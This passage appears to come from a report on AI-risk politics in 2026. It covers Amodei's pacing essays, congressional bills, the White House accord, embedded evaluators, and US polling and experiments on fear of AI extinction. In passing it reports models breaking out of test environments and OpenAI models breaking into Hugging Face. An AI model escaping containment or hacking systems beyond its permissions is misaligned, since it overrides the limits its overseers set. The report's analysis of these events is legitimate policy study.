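Anthropic committed only to the first step. He called on governments to make the other frontier companies take it too. Under his version of pacing, companies would take enough time to make each model safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had.

Amodei also explained why he had not supported the 2023 pause. He said the models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone in a significant way, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thought an extra year or two would be far more useful now, because researchers can see in current models what can go wrong. This is a reasonable argument about laboratory research, but it doesn't address the pause letter's call for time to develop shared safety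 rules, auditing and new regulators. None of those required a more capable model to study, and three years later most were still missing in the United States.

The botnet warning was frightening, but Amodei presented it as a worry and said what it depended on, so it was not overstated in the way Eliezer Yudkowsky's prediction was. The warning also has a deadline of September 2027, and by then tests should show whether AI agents can do anything like what it describes, even if no attack takes place.

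### Did the thread cause the essay?

The essay appeared four days after the thread, and that timing and Amodei's comment about Coxon suggest that the thread influenced it. But much of the essay's content predates the thread. Its title echoes the July staff letter, and Amodei had asked for compulsory outside tests in June. Anthropic had also already been working with METR on reviews of its risk reports.

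The evaluator pledge may have been in preparation before Coxon resigned. On 18 September Anthropic announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside the company. In Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each firm said it expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Large companies seldom negotiate a deal of that size in ten days. Most likely, Coxon affected when Amodei published, and perhaps how urgent he sounded, but most of the plan would have appeared anyway. Dated drafts of the essay would show whether this is right.

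### The replies

Musk wrote "Dario is right" on X. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reports that Altman agreed on the need to pace frontier AI development, promised outside oversight similar to Anthropic's and said he would have more to share soon. Neither position was new, since Altman had spoken of slowing down in July and Musk had signed the 2023 pause letter while starting his own AI company.

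Critics of the industry were more skeptical. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but objected to letting the industry police itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race that Amodei wanted to slow, and was about to go public. A general slowdown would benefit the company in the lead. Amodei came close to saying so when he wrote that coordinated pacing would not require developers to sacrifice commercial advantage. But he had also asked governments to impose the first step on everyone, so he was not arguing purely for self-regulation.

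On 13 September, reporters in Ireland asked Trump whether the AI industry should slow down or face more regulation. He said the United States could have guardrails, but that "very negative forces" were raising fears about things that would not happen. He also said that "whoever wins AI wins" and that the country was ahead of China.

Some Republicans suspected a money grab, and some critics claimed that somebody had orchestrated the panic. The suspicion about money doesn't fit Coxon well, because he gave up shares that were about to become much easier to sell. It is also unusual marketing for a company's head of alignment science to announce, weeks before a share sale, that the company has no plan. The suspicion is fairer to raise about Amodei, who kept his job and his stake. The speed of the replies isn't evidence of orchestration. It shows only that Coxon's colleagues already shared his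 fears, as hundreds of them had indicated in July. Nobody has published messages or an agreed schedule, which would be real evidence of a campaign.

The senior Democrat on a congressional committee told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong and that people who make such extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility. Yet the same lawmaker supported creating a special committee on AI, saying it would save other committees' staff from having to learn the subject. Coxon's warning failed to persuade this lawmaker but still helped produce support for the special committee.

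### Congress in the first ten days

Dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, called for urgent action. Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wrote on 9 September that Congress needed a special session on AI. Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, proposed a bipartisan select committee. Representative Ted Lieu, a Democrat, had been privately recommending one to his party's leaders. Hakeem Jeffries, who leads the House Democrats, had not decided whether to create the committee if his party won a majority in November. Some members disliked the idea because the new committee might take over subjects that existing committees handled.

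Sanders said that he and Representative Greg Casar would soon introduce a bill "to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence altogether". He justified the idea by saying that the people building the technology admitted the danger, which is the most direct link between the thread and a legislative proposal. But the bill he described went well beyond what Coxon had asked for. The Future of Life Institute had demanded a ban on superintelligence in its October 2025 statement, and Sanders had called for AI regulation before.

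Other proposals that gained prominence that week predated the thread. Lieu promoted a bill he had already introduced with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, that would require developers to build in a human-operated "kill switch". Moran urged Congress to be deliberate and said AI had to flourish. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pushed for a vote on AI safety. In September 2025, they had introduced a bill for federal testing of advanced AI. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill the following week. Legislators can rarely draft a bill that fast, so the work had presumably begun before Coxon resigned.

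None of this moved the Republican leadership. The House was due to sit for only four more days before a six-week election recess, and Speaker Mike Johnson planned to use some of that time for a narrow bill on data centres. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that 11 AI bills had cleared committee over the summer and that, by 17 September, none had reached the House floor. Many Democrats were already talking about what they would do in 2027 if they won.

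In Kingdon's terms, the problem had wide attention and proposals were ready, but the people who controlled the House calendar did not want to act. Although the thread changed what members of Congress talked about within a day, it did not change what they could vote on.

### The three proposals of December

By 4 December, three substantial proposals on frontier AI were before Congress, but none had become law. Hashim and colleagues found that all three shared a basic design, in which a new regulator in the Commerce Department would organise tests of advanced models and the government could block dangerous ones.

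| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsor | Lori Trahan (Democrat), for the revised version | Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) |
| First appeared | Draft in June; bill on 23 July | Early December | Discussion draft in early December |
| Relation to the thread | Earlier, but later revised | Later | Later |
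| Distinctive feature | No binding federal safety standards | Approval required before a developer releases an advanced model | Government evaluators inside companies, and power to limit how fast capabilities grow |

The September thread cannot have produced the core of the FRONTIER Act, which was already in the bill of 23 July. Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte had presented a draft at the start of June that would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The July bill still aimed to replace a patchwork of state rules with uniform national ones. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists its main requirements as risk-management plans, independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, with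 heavier duties for larger developers.

By December, the bill had been revised to leave stronger state laws in force, as the other two proposals do. Hashim and colleagues called this a remarkable shift in what was politically acceptable. It is a large one, given that Republicans had spent much of 2025 trying to stop the states from regulating AI at all. Possible causes include the thread, the summer's hacking incidents and pressure from advocacy groups, which were urging the Senate in September not to trade strong state laws for weak federal ones. The bill's successive drafts would show when the clause overriding stronger state laws disappeared, but perhaps not why.

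The MONITOR Act has a different origin. Hashim and colleagues observed that its licensing system would in effect formalize what the Trump administration was already doing case by case. That practice began with Claude Mythos Preview in the spring, months before Coxon became widely known.

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to what Amodei and Coxon asked for, because it addresses the speed of development as well as the release of finished models. It would also make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to third parties. But most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Even if Congress passed it immediately, they would begin in mid-2028, and "AI 2027" now forecasts an intelligence explosion in 2027.

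### The White House accord

Sixteen days after dismissing the fears, Trump hosted the heads of the AI companies at the White House. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which he called "morally binding" and compared to a constitution. It called for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. It referred only vaguely to future laws or regulations.

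The signatories disagreed about what the accord meant. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". David Sacks, Trump's adviser, presented it as proof that the president had led the companies to accept responsibility for safety. Basu described it as formal industry self-regulation, adopted in response to the most alarming run of safety failures so far.

The accord's contents suggest that Amodei's essay had some influence. Seventeen days earlier he had asked for outside evaluators in every frontier company, and the accord endorsed the idea. Altman's agreement made it easier for others to sign, since no company had to fear being the only one to let inspectors in. But outside audits were not a new idea, and Trump had his own motive, which was to show that the industry could govern itself without Congress. By early December a White House body called the SI Force had attached a deadline to the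 accord's call for outside evaluators, telling frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by the 31st.

Amodei's third step also made a little progress. In a later essay, he praised the White House for moving during a state visit in September to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline lets governments warn each other about an accident, but it doesn't limit how fast either side develops AI.

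### Letting the evaluators in

Anthropic kept its first promise quickly. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, said that a team from METR had begun work with access like an employee's. Accenture and SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, were also evaluating Anthropic, and the company was in early talks with Hugging Face.

In its first results, published on 5 November, METR found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). This is close to the 1.9 multiplier that "AI 2027" forecast for the end of 2026, though the two figures may not measure quite the same thing. It is also evidence from outside Anthropic for Amodei's claim that progress had sped up.

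In a second document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. An outside evaluator thus publicly questioned how a company had applied its own rules, which is the main thing the arrangement was meant to allow.

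Readers could not check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information and used it on a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the material could help other developers go faster. That is a legitimate reason in an essay about slowing AI down, though it also serves a company's interest in protecting its trade secrets. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk and to disclose that Anthropic had removed evidence, so outsiders at least know how much they are taking on trust.

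The other difficulty is that Anthropic pays Accenture to evaluate it, though Anthropic itself said that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). When it announced the partnership, no standards existed for what embedded evaluators should be allowed to see or how they should report it. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, found doubts about evaluators' independence and about whether the science of testing was good enough. Permanent access could improve testing, because evaluators can watch a model during training instead of testing it briefly at the end. But it could also make evaluators less independent, if working beside a company's staff every day leads them to see things as the staff do.

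### What Anthropic asked Congress for

That autumn, Anthropic's lobbying was less consistent with its warnings. On 16 October *Politico* published a leaked draft of a federal AI bill that the company had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it could make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder than before. He also feared that passing a weak law would use up a rare chance to legislate and prevent a stronger law later. The draft is hard to reconcile with Amodei's promise in June of money to support a bill that would let the government block his own company's models.

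Six weeks later, and eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei (2026) took a stricter position in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He proposed that federal law include five things: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and measures to pace the frontier more generally. He wanted the law to be mostly a minimum that states could exceed, and he did not want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits. He still considered a pause infeasible and undesirable. He wrote that Anthropic had taken first steps towards following the five principles voluntarily and hoped to make them formal over time.

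The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz strongly agreed about the states and liability. But his *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) rejected Amodei's belief that a leading company makes the industry safer by setting a good example. He argued that a company that leads in order to set an example also makes its rivals move faster, and he thought Anthropic's best practices were still woefully inadequate. Amodei conceded part of this, writing that being ahead "also accelerates the field".

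Anthropic may have changed its policy between the essay and the leaked draft, perhaps under criticism, or it may say one thing in public and ask for another in private. The proposals it lobbies for, out of December's three, will show more about its position than either document.

### A slowdown in court

Amodei's second step, common standards and a shared limit on how fast companies improve AI, immediately raised a legal problem. American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to hold back what they offer, because this harms their customers. An agreement to improve AI more slowly could fall under that rule even if its purpose was good. Amodei had acknowledged that some forms of coordination would be legally difficult and had asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety talks. Altman said that safety work did not need to wait for a waiver.

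On 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company. They alleged that the leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement, according to the Associated Press report *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (September 2026). Their claim depends on the companies having meant what they said and acted on it together, though many of the companies' critics believed the opposite. The public record contains statements of agreement in principle but no agreed limit on anything, and American courts usually want more than similar public remarks before they find a conspiracy.

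The suit could still make lawyers nervous about any joint meeting. In November, most of the antitrust experts who answered a question for the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would probably be enough for companies to share test methods or incident reports. An agreement to delay new models would restrict competition much more, and companies would be unwise to try one without a law that allows it.

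### The models of November

Two months after endorsing a slower pace, the leading companies released their strongest public models yet. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, and OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. Frontier models had scored under 1% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar environments, when the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March. In November, Fable 5.2 scored 79% and Astra 70.3% on the standard version, according to Mowshowitz's posts on the two models.

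These releases broke no specific promise. Amodei had written that progress would still seem fast, and had made a slower rate conditional on coordination that did not yet exist. Altman had promised outside oversight but not fewer models. The companies set no targets for how often they would release models, how much computing power they would use or how much of their research AI would be allowed to do, so outsiders cannot tell whether November's models came later than they would have without the September pledges. METR's access to Anthropic's internal data might eventually allow such an estimate for Anthropic.

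The financial evidence is also mixed. Altman said in September that OpenAI would delay its share offering until it could "make confident safety decisions". That could be a sacrifice, although the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time. Anthropic went ahead with its offering and warned buyers in its leaked prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", nearly the same terms Coxon had used. Companies list even unlikely dangers in such documents to protect themselves from lawsuits. The warning did not deter investors, who bought about $81 billion of shares in the largest public offering on record, the Associated Press reported in November.

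## Whether the public has grown tired of AI warnings

The share of American liberals concerned that AI would end humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. Among conservatives it hardly changed, going from 45% to 44%. If repeated warnings had worn people out, concern should have fallen or levelled off in both groups.

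The comparison is possible only because YouGov, a polling company, asks the same question repeatedly. According to Our World in Data, most surveys about AI cover a single point in time, so comparable figures over several years are rare.

### The same question since April 2023

On 3 April 2023, five days after the pause letter appeared, YouGov (2023) first asked people how concerned they were, if at all, about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth". The table combines those who were very concerned with those who were somewhat concerned.

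| Date of poll | Sample | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 20,810 | 46% |
| 7–11 April 2023 | 1,000 | 46% |
| 20 November 2023 | 1,989 | 43% |
| 27 November–3 December 2024 | 1,110 | 36% |
| 5–7 March 2025 | 1,132 | 37% |
| 27–30 June 2025 | 1,112 | 43% |
| 31 March–2 April 2026 | 1,099 | 45% |

Critics of the first poll had complained that the earlier questions, about superhuman AI and the proposed pause, put people in a fearful mood. In the second poll, YouGov moved the pause question to the end and listed AI among nine possible causes of extinction. The share worried about AI was still 46%, so the order of the questions seems to matter little. AI ranked fifth of the nine, well behind nuclear weapons and world war, which each worried 66%.

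MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reported that concern then fell to 36% by late 2024, the lowest figure in the series. The ten-point drop is too large to be sampling error and is the best polling evidence for alarm fatigue, but it fits Downs's issue-attention cycle equally well.

The recovery is harder to reconcile with fatigue. Concern rose by nine points over the next 16 months, while readers got more warnings than before, including "AI 2027", the statement on superintelligence and Matt Shumer's essay. If each warning had made people less responsive, concern should have kept falling.

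In April 2026 the public as a whole was no more worried about extinction than in the week after the pause letter. The series does not show whether the letter itself raised concern, because YouGov first asked the question after it came out.

Pew Research Center (2026) has an older series, though it is about AI in daily life. It asks Americans whether the growing use of AI makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The share who were more concerned than excited was 37% in November 2021 and 38% in December 2022, then jumped to 52% by the start of August 2023. ChatGPT's rapid spread, GPT-4, the pause letter and the extinction statement all fell within or close to those months, so nobody can say how much of the jump the letters caused.

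Since then Pew's figure has stayed between 50% and 52%. This plateau might be a sign of fatigue, but the question would also miss many changes in opinion. Someone who was mildly worried in 2023 and is terrified now would give the same answer both times. The total also hides differences between groups. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) found that concern among young adults had continued to rise.

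### Liberals and conservatives move apart

Democrats and Republicans feared AI at similar rates at first. In August 2023, 75% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans told YouGov that AI could someday threaten humanity's existence, according to WIOD's *Poll* (2023). Clearer Thinking analysed data from October 2025 and found that political alignment had no statistically significant effect on overall concern.

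The gap was still small in the spring of 2026. YouGov's *AI* (2026), the April poll in the table, found that 52% of Democrats and 48% of Republicans were concerned about extinction, a difference that chance could easily produce. Independents were the least concerned, at 38%. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that by 18–21 September, 53% of Democrats but only 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. The two polls used different questions, and party is not the same as ideology, so they can't date the split exactly, but they suggest that much of it opened during 2026.

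Political division explains this pattern better than fatigue does. Fatigue should depend mainly on how many warnings a person has heard, and nothing suggests that liberals heard fewer. Over the same period, Republican leaders such as JD Vance and Donald Trump told their voters not to worry. Liberals may also have grown more suspicious of AI because the administration was promoting it.

Who gives the warning probably matters too. Engagious (2026), which tests political messages, told respondents that they should worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of them. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. If conservatives distrust the people giving the warnings, fewer warnings would not persuade them.

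Fatigue could still partly explain why conservatives' concern did not rise between 2023 and 2026, even though the evidence of danger became much stronger as models grew more capable and broke out of test environments. Conservatives may have stopped listening to the warnings, or they may have followed their party's leaders. A survey could distinguish these explanations only if it recorded how many warnings each person had seen.

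In late July 2026, YouGov found that majorities in both parties thought AI was advancing too quickly, though the share was larger among Democrats (68%) than Republicans (56%). Only 2% of Americans thought it was advancing too slowly, so few politicians who want faster development can claim that their own voters are asking for it.

### The polls after the September thread

Several pollsters surveyed Americans in the month after Jacob Coxon's resignation thread. The London firm Public First questioned 2,064 adults online for *Politico* on 13–15 September. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. About half believed that AI leaders who give such warnings are sincere, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing.

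Landymore (2026) covered the same poll in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*. A single poll can't show the change that "now" implies. "Terrified" is also too strong, because the majority includes everyone who saw only a moderate risk.

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, found that 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". The gap between this figure and YouGov's 45% from April doesn't show that concern soared. A threat to survival is much broader than the end of the human race, and people can be concerned that something "could potentially" happen without thinking it likely.

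Questions about how likely AI is to destroy humanity show how badly such comparisons can go wrong.

| Date | What the pollster asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | Likelihood of AI wiping out humanity, in a list of nine causes | 44% at least somewhat likely |
| October 2025 | Likelihood that AI will destroy humanity | 53% somewhat or very likely |
| May–June 2026 | Likelihood that humanity will go extinct because of AI (registered voters only) | 27% likely |
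| September 2026 | Risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 63% moderate or higher |

Differences in the questions, the available answers and the samples are much more likely to explain most of the variation in the table than real changes in opinion are. Otherwise, fear would have halved in eight months and then more than doubled in three. The October 2025 figure comes from a Yahoo News and YouGov survey of 1,770 adults, described in SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). The September figure counts people who saw a moderate risk, many of whom would not call extinction likely.

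The results change again when people have to compare AI with other dangers. When YouGov asked people in several Western countries to choose the three most likely causes of human extinction from a list, only 9–16% included robots or AI, while 53–65% chose nuclear war.

Support for a pause depends on the alternatives offered. In the *Politico* poll, 48% said AI was "good enough" and that developers should pause to reduce the risks, while 31% wanted them to continue. Even Trump voters favoured a pause, by 44% to 40%. When Quinnipiac offered four choices, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety, while 47% preferred to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported on 18 September that Americans wanted slower development rather than a halt. Many people who choose a pause over continuing would probably accept a slowdown, which is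 closer to what Coxon and Amodei had asked for.

The last of these polls, by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, found that 64% thought AI was developing "too fast", according to Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). YouGov had found almost the same share, 63%, in July, six weeks before the thread. The high figures published in the autumn are therefore poor evidence that the thread created the public's unease. The match doesn't prove that the thread had no effect, because the polls used different wording and samples.

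### Before and after a famous text

The fairest way to measure a single text's effect on public opinion is to compare answers to the same question, asked by the same pollster shortly before and shortly after the text appeared. Few such comparisons exist, and those that do show little change in opinion.

Polling on the pause letter's proposal began only after the letter was published. In YouGov's poll of 3 April 2023, 69% supported a six-month pause. When YouGov repeated the wording on 7–11 April, support was 61%. The drop could reflect fading enthusiasm, but it could also reflect a change in question order or sampling error, since only about a third of the 1,000 respondents got that version and the margin of error was at least five points. Support was almost the same, at 60%, when the question included the critics' arguments.

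YouGov (2025) polled people before and after "AI 2027" was published on 3 April 2025, and found that concern about extinction rose from 37% in March to 43% in June. Each poll had a margin of error of about four points, so a six-point rise is near the limit of what chance could produce. If the rise was real, it amounts to roughly 16 million adults, far more than visited the scenario's website. Most of them can't have read it, though some may have heard about it in the news.

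The February 2026 essays on jobs reached a far larger audience but also had little visible effect. YouGov's *Acceptability of AI Uses* (2026), a poll from 8–10 January, found that 26% expected AI to affect society positively. That figure rose slightly to 31% in the poll that began on 31 March, although alarming essays should have lowered it.

Workers' fears for their own jobs were even steadier. In July 2023, YouGov found that 35% of workers were worried about losing their job or some of their hours to AI. The share was 35% in March 2024, 34% that August, 35% in June 2025 and 36% in the spring of 2026, weeks after Shumer's essay.

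People did become more pessimistic about jobs in general. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that the share expecting AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026. Gallup (2026) and Pew recorded smaller rises on their own questions, Gallup from 73% to 79% and Pew from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026. Many Americans who expected AI to take jobs did not expect to lose their own. The essays may have contributed to the rise in pessimism, but so may news of layoffs and people's own experience of better models.

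Quinnipiac also polled before and after the summer's hacking incidents, the staff letter and Coxon's thread. In September, 53% thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. The question is about everyday life, so it could miss a rise in fear of extinction. Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed American adults in February and March and again in June and July, with many of the same questions about AI. A third round would be a better test of the thread's effect than any of the September polls.

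Attention to a text can fade much faster than opinion changes. About three-fifths of the views Coxon's posts received in their first five days came on the first night. Daily search traffic and counts of news articles would measure the same kind of decline in attention, but people can stop searching for a subject and still be afraid of it.

### Worried, but about other things first

People can worry about AI without voting on it. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a survey of 3,008 registered voters from 29 May to 3 June 2026. Of these voters, 27% said that humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not name AI as a top issue, which leaves about 2% who did both. Most of the 6% must therefore have had other concerns about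 AI, such as jobs.

It is unfair to say that the rest don't care, because voters could choose only two issues, and somebody who fears extinction in ten years may still have to pay this month's rent. They may also doubt that politicians can do anything about it. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites Fox News polling in which 39% were confident in the federal government's ability to regulate AI in 2023 and 36% in January 2026. It also cites a survey in which 29% chose higher electricity costs as their main worry as AI improves and 21% chose lost jobs.

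People can also support AI policies without treating them as a priority. Engagious found that people supported all six policies it tested, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Alarm texts have helped to publicise some of these policies, such as an off switch for use in a crisis. A legislator would probably have public support for passing such a law, but would face little punishment for not doing so.

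### The November midterms

Neither party entered the election year with an advantage on AI. In an NBC News poll, which The Greek Courier (2026) reposted in March, 20% of voters said Republicans were better at handling it and 19% said Democrats. A third said neither party was good at it. On every other issue in the poll, more voters chose each party than did on AI.

Together with the 6% in June, this makes it unlikely that AI decided many votes in November. Both polls came before the thread, which may have made AI more important to voters in the autumn. To show that AI changed a result, an analyst would need an exit poll that listed AI among the issues, or a comparison of otherwise similar districts where only some candidates campaigned on it. The AI industry could also have influenced the elections through its fund, Leading the Future, which could pay for advertisements on any subject.

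### Using what they fear

Americans used AI more even as they grew more worried about it. YouGov found that 32% used AI tools at least weekly in June 2025 and 37% did in the spring of 2026. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026) also reported rising use and worsening opinions of AI. In an October 2025 survey, 53% of respondents thought AI was likely to destroy humanity, but 85% of those who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful.

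The fear may still be sincere, because one person who gives up a chatbot makes no difference to the risk of extinction and may fall behind at work. Using AI does not seem to make people less worried about extinction. In April 2023, 63% of those who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned that AI would end humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. Even so, in June 2025, 51% of weekly users expected AI to be good for society, while 27% expected it to be bad.

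One hint that worry may affect habits comes from YouGov (2026), which found in March that very liberal Americans were more likely than very conservative ones to have tried AI (71% to 61%) but less likely to use it regularly (18% to 28%). Some liberals may be limiting their use on principle. Differences in age or occupation could also explain the gap, which existed before the sharpest warnings of 2026.

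## What research on false alarms and fear predicts

Polls found no steady decline in concern about AI, but they can't show what effect any one warning had, because the people who heard it were also following the news and listening to their party's leaders. Researchers can measure a message's effect in an experiment by showing it to some randomly chosen people and not to others. They have run several such experiments on AI, and have studied fear and false alarms for much longer in medicine, weather forecasting and climate policy.

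An overstated warning could do harm in at least five ways. People may stop trusting an author whose prediction failed. They may hear so many warnings that they stop reacting (habituation). They may resent being pressured, or suspect that the author has something to sell. And if they associate the warning with one political party, supporters of the other may reject it for that reason alone. Resentment, suspicion and partisanship can weaken even the first warning a person hears. Lost trust and habituation take longer to develop, and most of the AI experiments can't detect them because they show people one message in one sitting.

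### Do extinction warnings crowd out present harms?

Critics of the 2023 pause letter objected that talk of extinction distracts from people AI is already harming. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this between February and June 2024 in three online experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. One group read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. Another read about immediate harms, a third about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

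The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of how capable AI is of causing a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. Ratings of its capability to cause immediate harm also rose, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and by a statistically uncertain 0.12 in the third. Whichever headlines people had read, they thought immediate harms were more likely than catastrophic ones.

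One result was in the direction the critics predicted. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the many hypotheses they were testing, the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. In the third and largest experiment, the difference was 0.11 points in the other direction and could easily have been due to chance.

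This is good evidence that a reader can worry about extinction without worrying less about bias or lost jobs. But *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the experiments don't show what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention. A committee has a fixed number of hearings and an agency has a fixed budget, so taking up one risk may mean doing less about another. Britain's AI Security Institute may have made such a trade-off when it gave up work on bias.

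### What frightening articles do to their readers

A single warning also raised concern in other experiments. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes a test in which 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia each read one story about harm from AI. Every story increased concern, and stories about an identifiable victim increased it more than stories that relied on statistics.

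In *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk*, Johanna, a master's student at Oxford, reports assigning 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three articles about catastrophic risks from AI. One article covered only the dangers, another stressed promising efforts to reduce them, and the third moved from fear to hope. The article covering only the dangers raised perceived risk and support for a six-month pause the most. Among its readers, 9% called the risk of extinction "extremely high", compared with 2% of the control group.

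But readers found the frightening article less credible than the others, which offset part of its effect. All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. The hopeful one increased it most, apparently because its readers were more confident that regulation would work, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance. Johanna cautioned that the dissertation had tested too many things without firm hypotheses. It also used only one article for each tone, so something other than tone may have made one more believable. Still, it suggests that an alarming text can lose credibility as soon as people read it, before any forecast has failed.

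People who already know the arguments may not respond at all. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of 89 people who attended a Harvard discussion in March 2026 about Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would lead to extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. Of those who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate and nobody lowered it. None of the self-described experts raised theirs, and 20% lowered it. The audience had chosen to attend and there was no control group, so these figures are weak evidence about the general public. The experts' reaction could be habituation, or they may have made up their minds long before.

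Raising concern is also different from getting people to act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) asked 1,063 Americans which messages would make them most likely to sign a petition or contact a representative. Participants saw four of 18 messages at a time and picked the most and least compelling. Of the six themes, jobs did best, followed by children, and extinction came last.

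Several of the researchers work for organisations that want the public to demand AI regulation, so they had no obvious reason to play down the danger. But their method only ranks messages against each other, so a message can come last and still persuade some people. The result gives campaigners a reason to talk about jobs, but it isn't evidence that talking about extinction backfires.

### Suspicion of the messenger

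The most relevant evidence on suspicion of motive comes from focus groups that Engagious held in July and August 2026. Participants turned a dial to show their reactions while they listened to a script. The July script included warnings from AI executives, which left conservatives unconvinced. For August, Engagious replaced those warnings with an account of how OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard of the incident, many were horrified, and conservatives now found catastrophic risks plausible.

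Listeners don't need to trust someone describing an incident as much as someone making a forecast, which could explain the change. Engagious called the effect "sizable" but didn't publish its size or the number of participants. It also changed other parts of the script. A proper test would give everyone the same warning and tell only half of them that its author owned shares in an AI company.

Many people share this suspicion. In a June 2025 survey of about 10,000 people in five countries, which Trippenbach and colleagues cite, 42% thought AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind, while 33% thought they did. A chief executive who warns about AI therefore starts with a partly hostile audience.

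Overstated promises did no better with the focus groups. When participants heard an optimistic script, they did not believe many of its claims about health, food and the economy. They were also unimpressed by the idea of AI as an "infinitely patient tutor" for children, which Marc Andreessen had made prominent in 2023.

### Does fear backfire?

Health campaigns have used fear for decades, so there is far more evidence about its effects in medicine than in AI. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined 248 samples totalling 27,372 people. On average, frightening messages moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour 0.29 standard deviations in the intended direction, which put the average recipient closer to the recommended position than about 61% of the comparison group.

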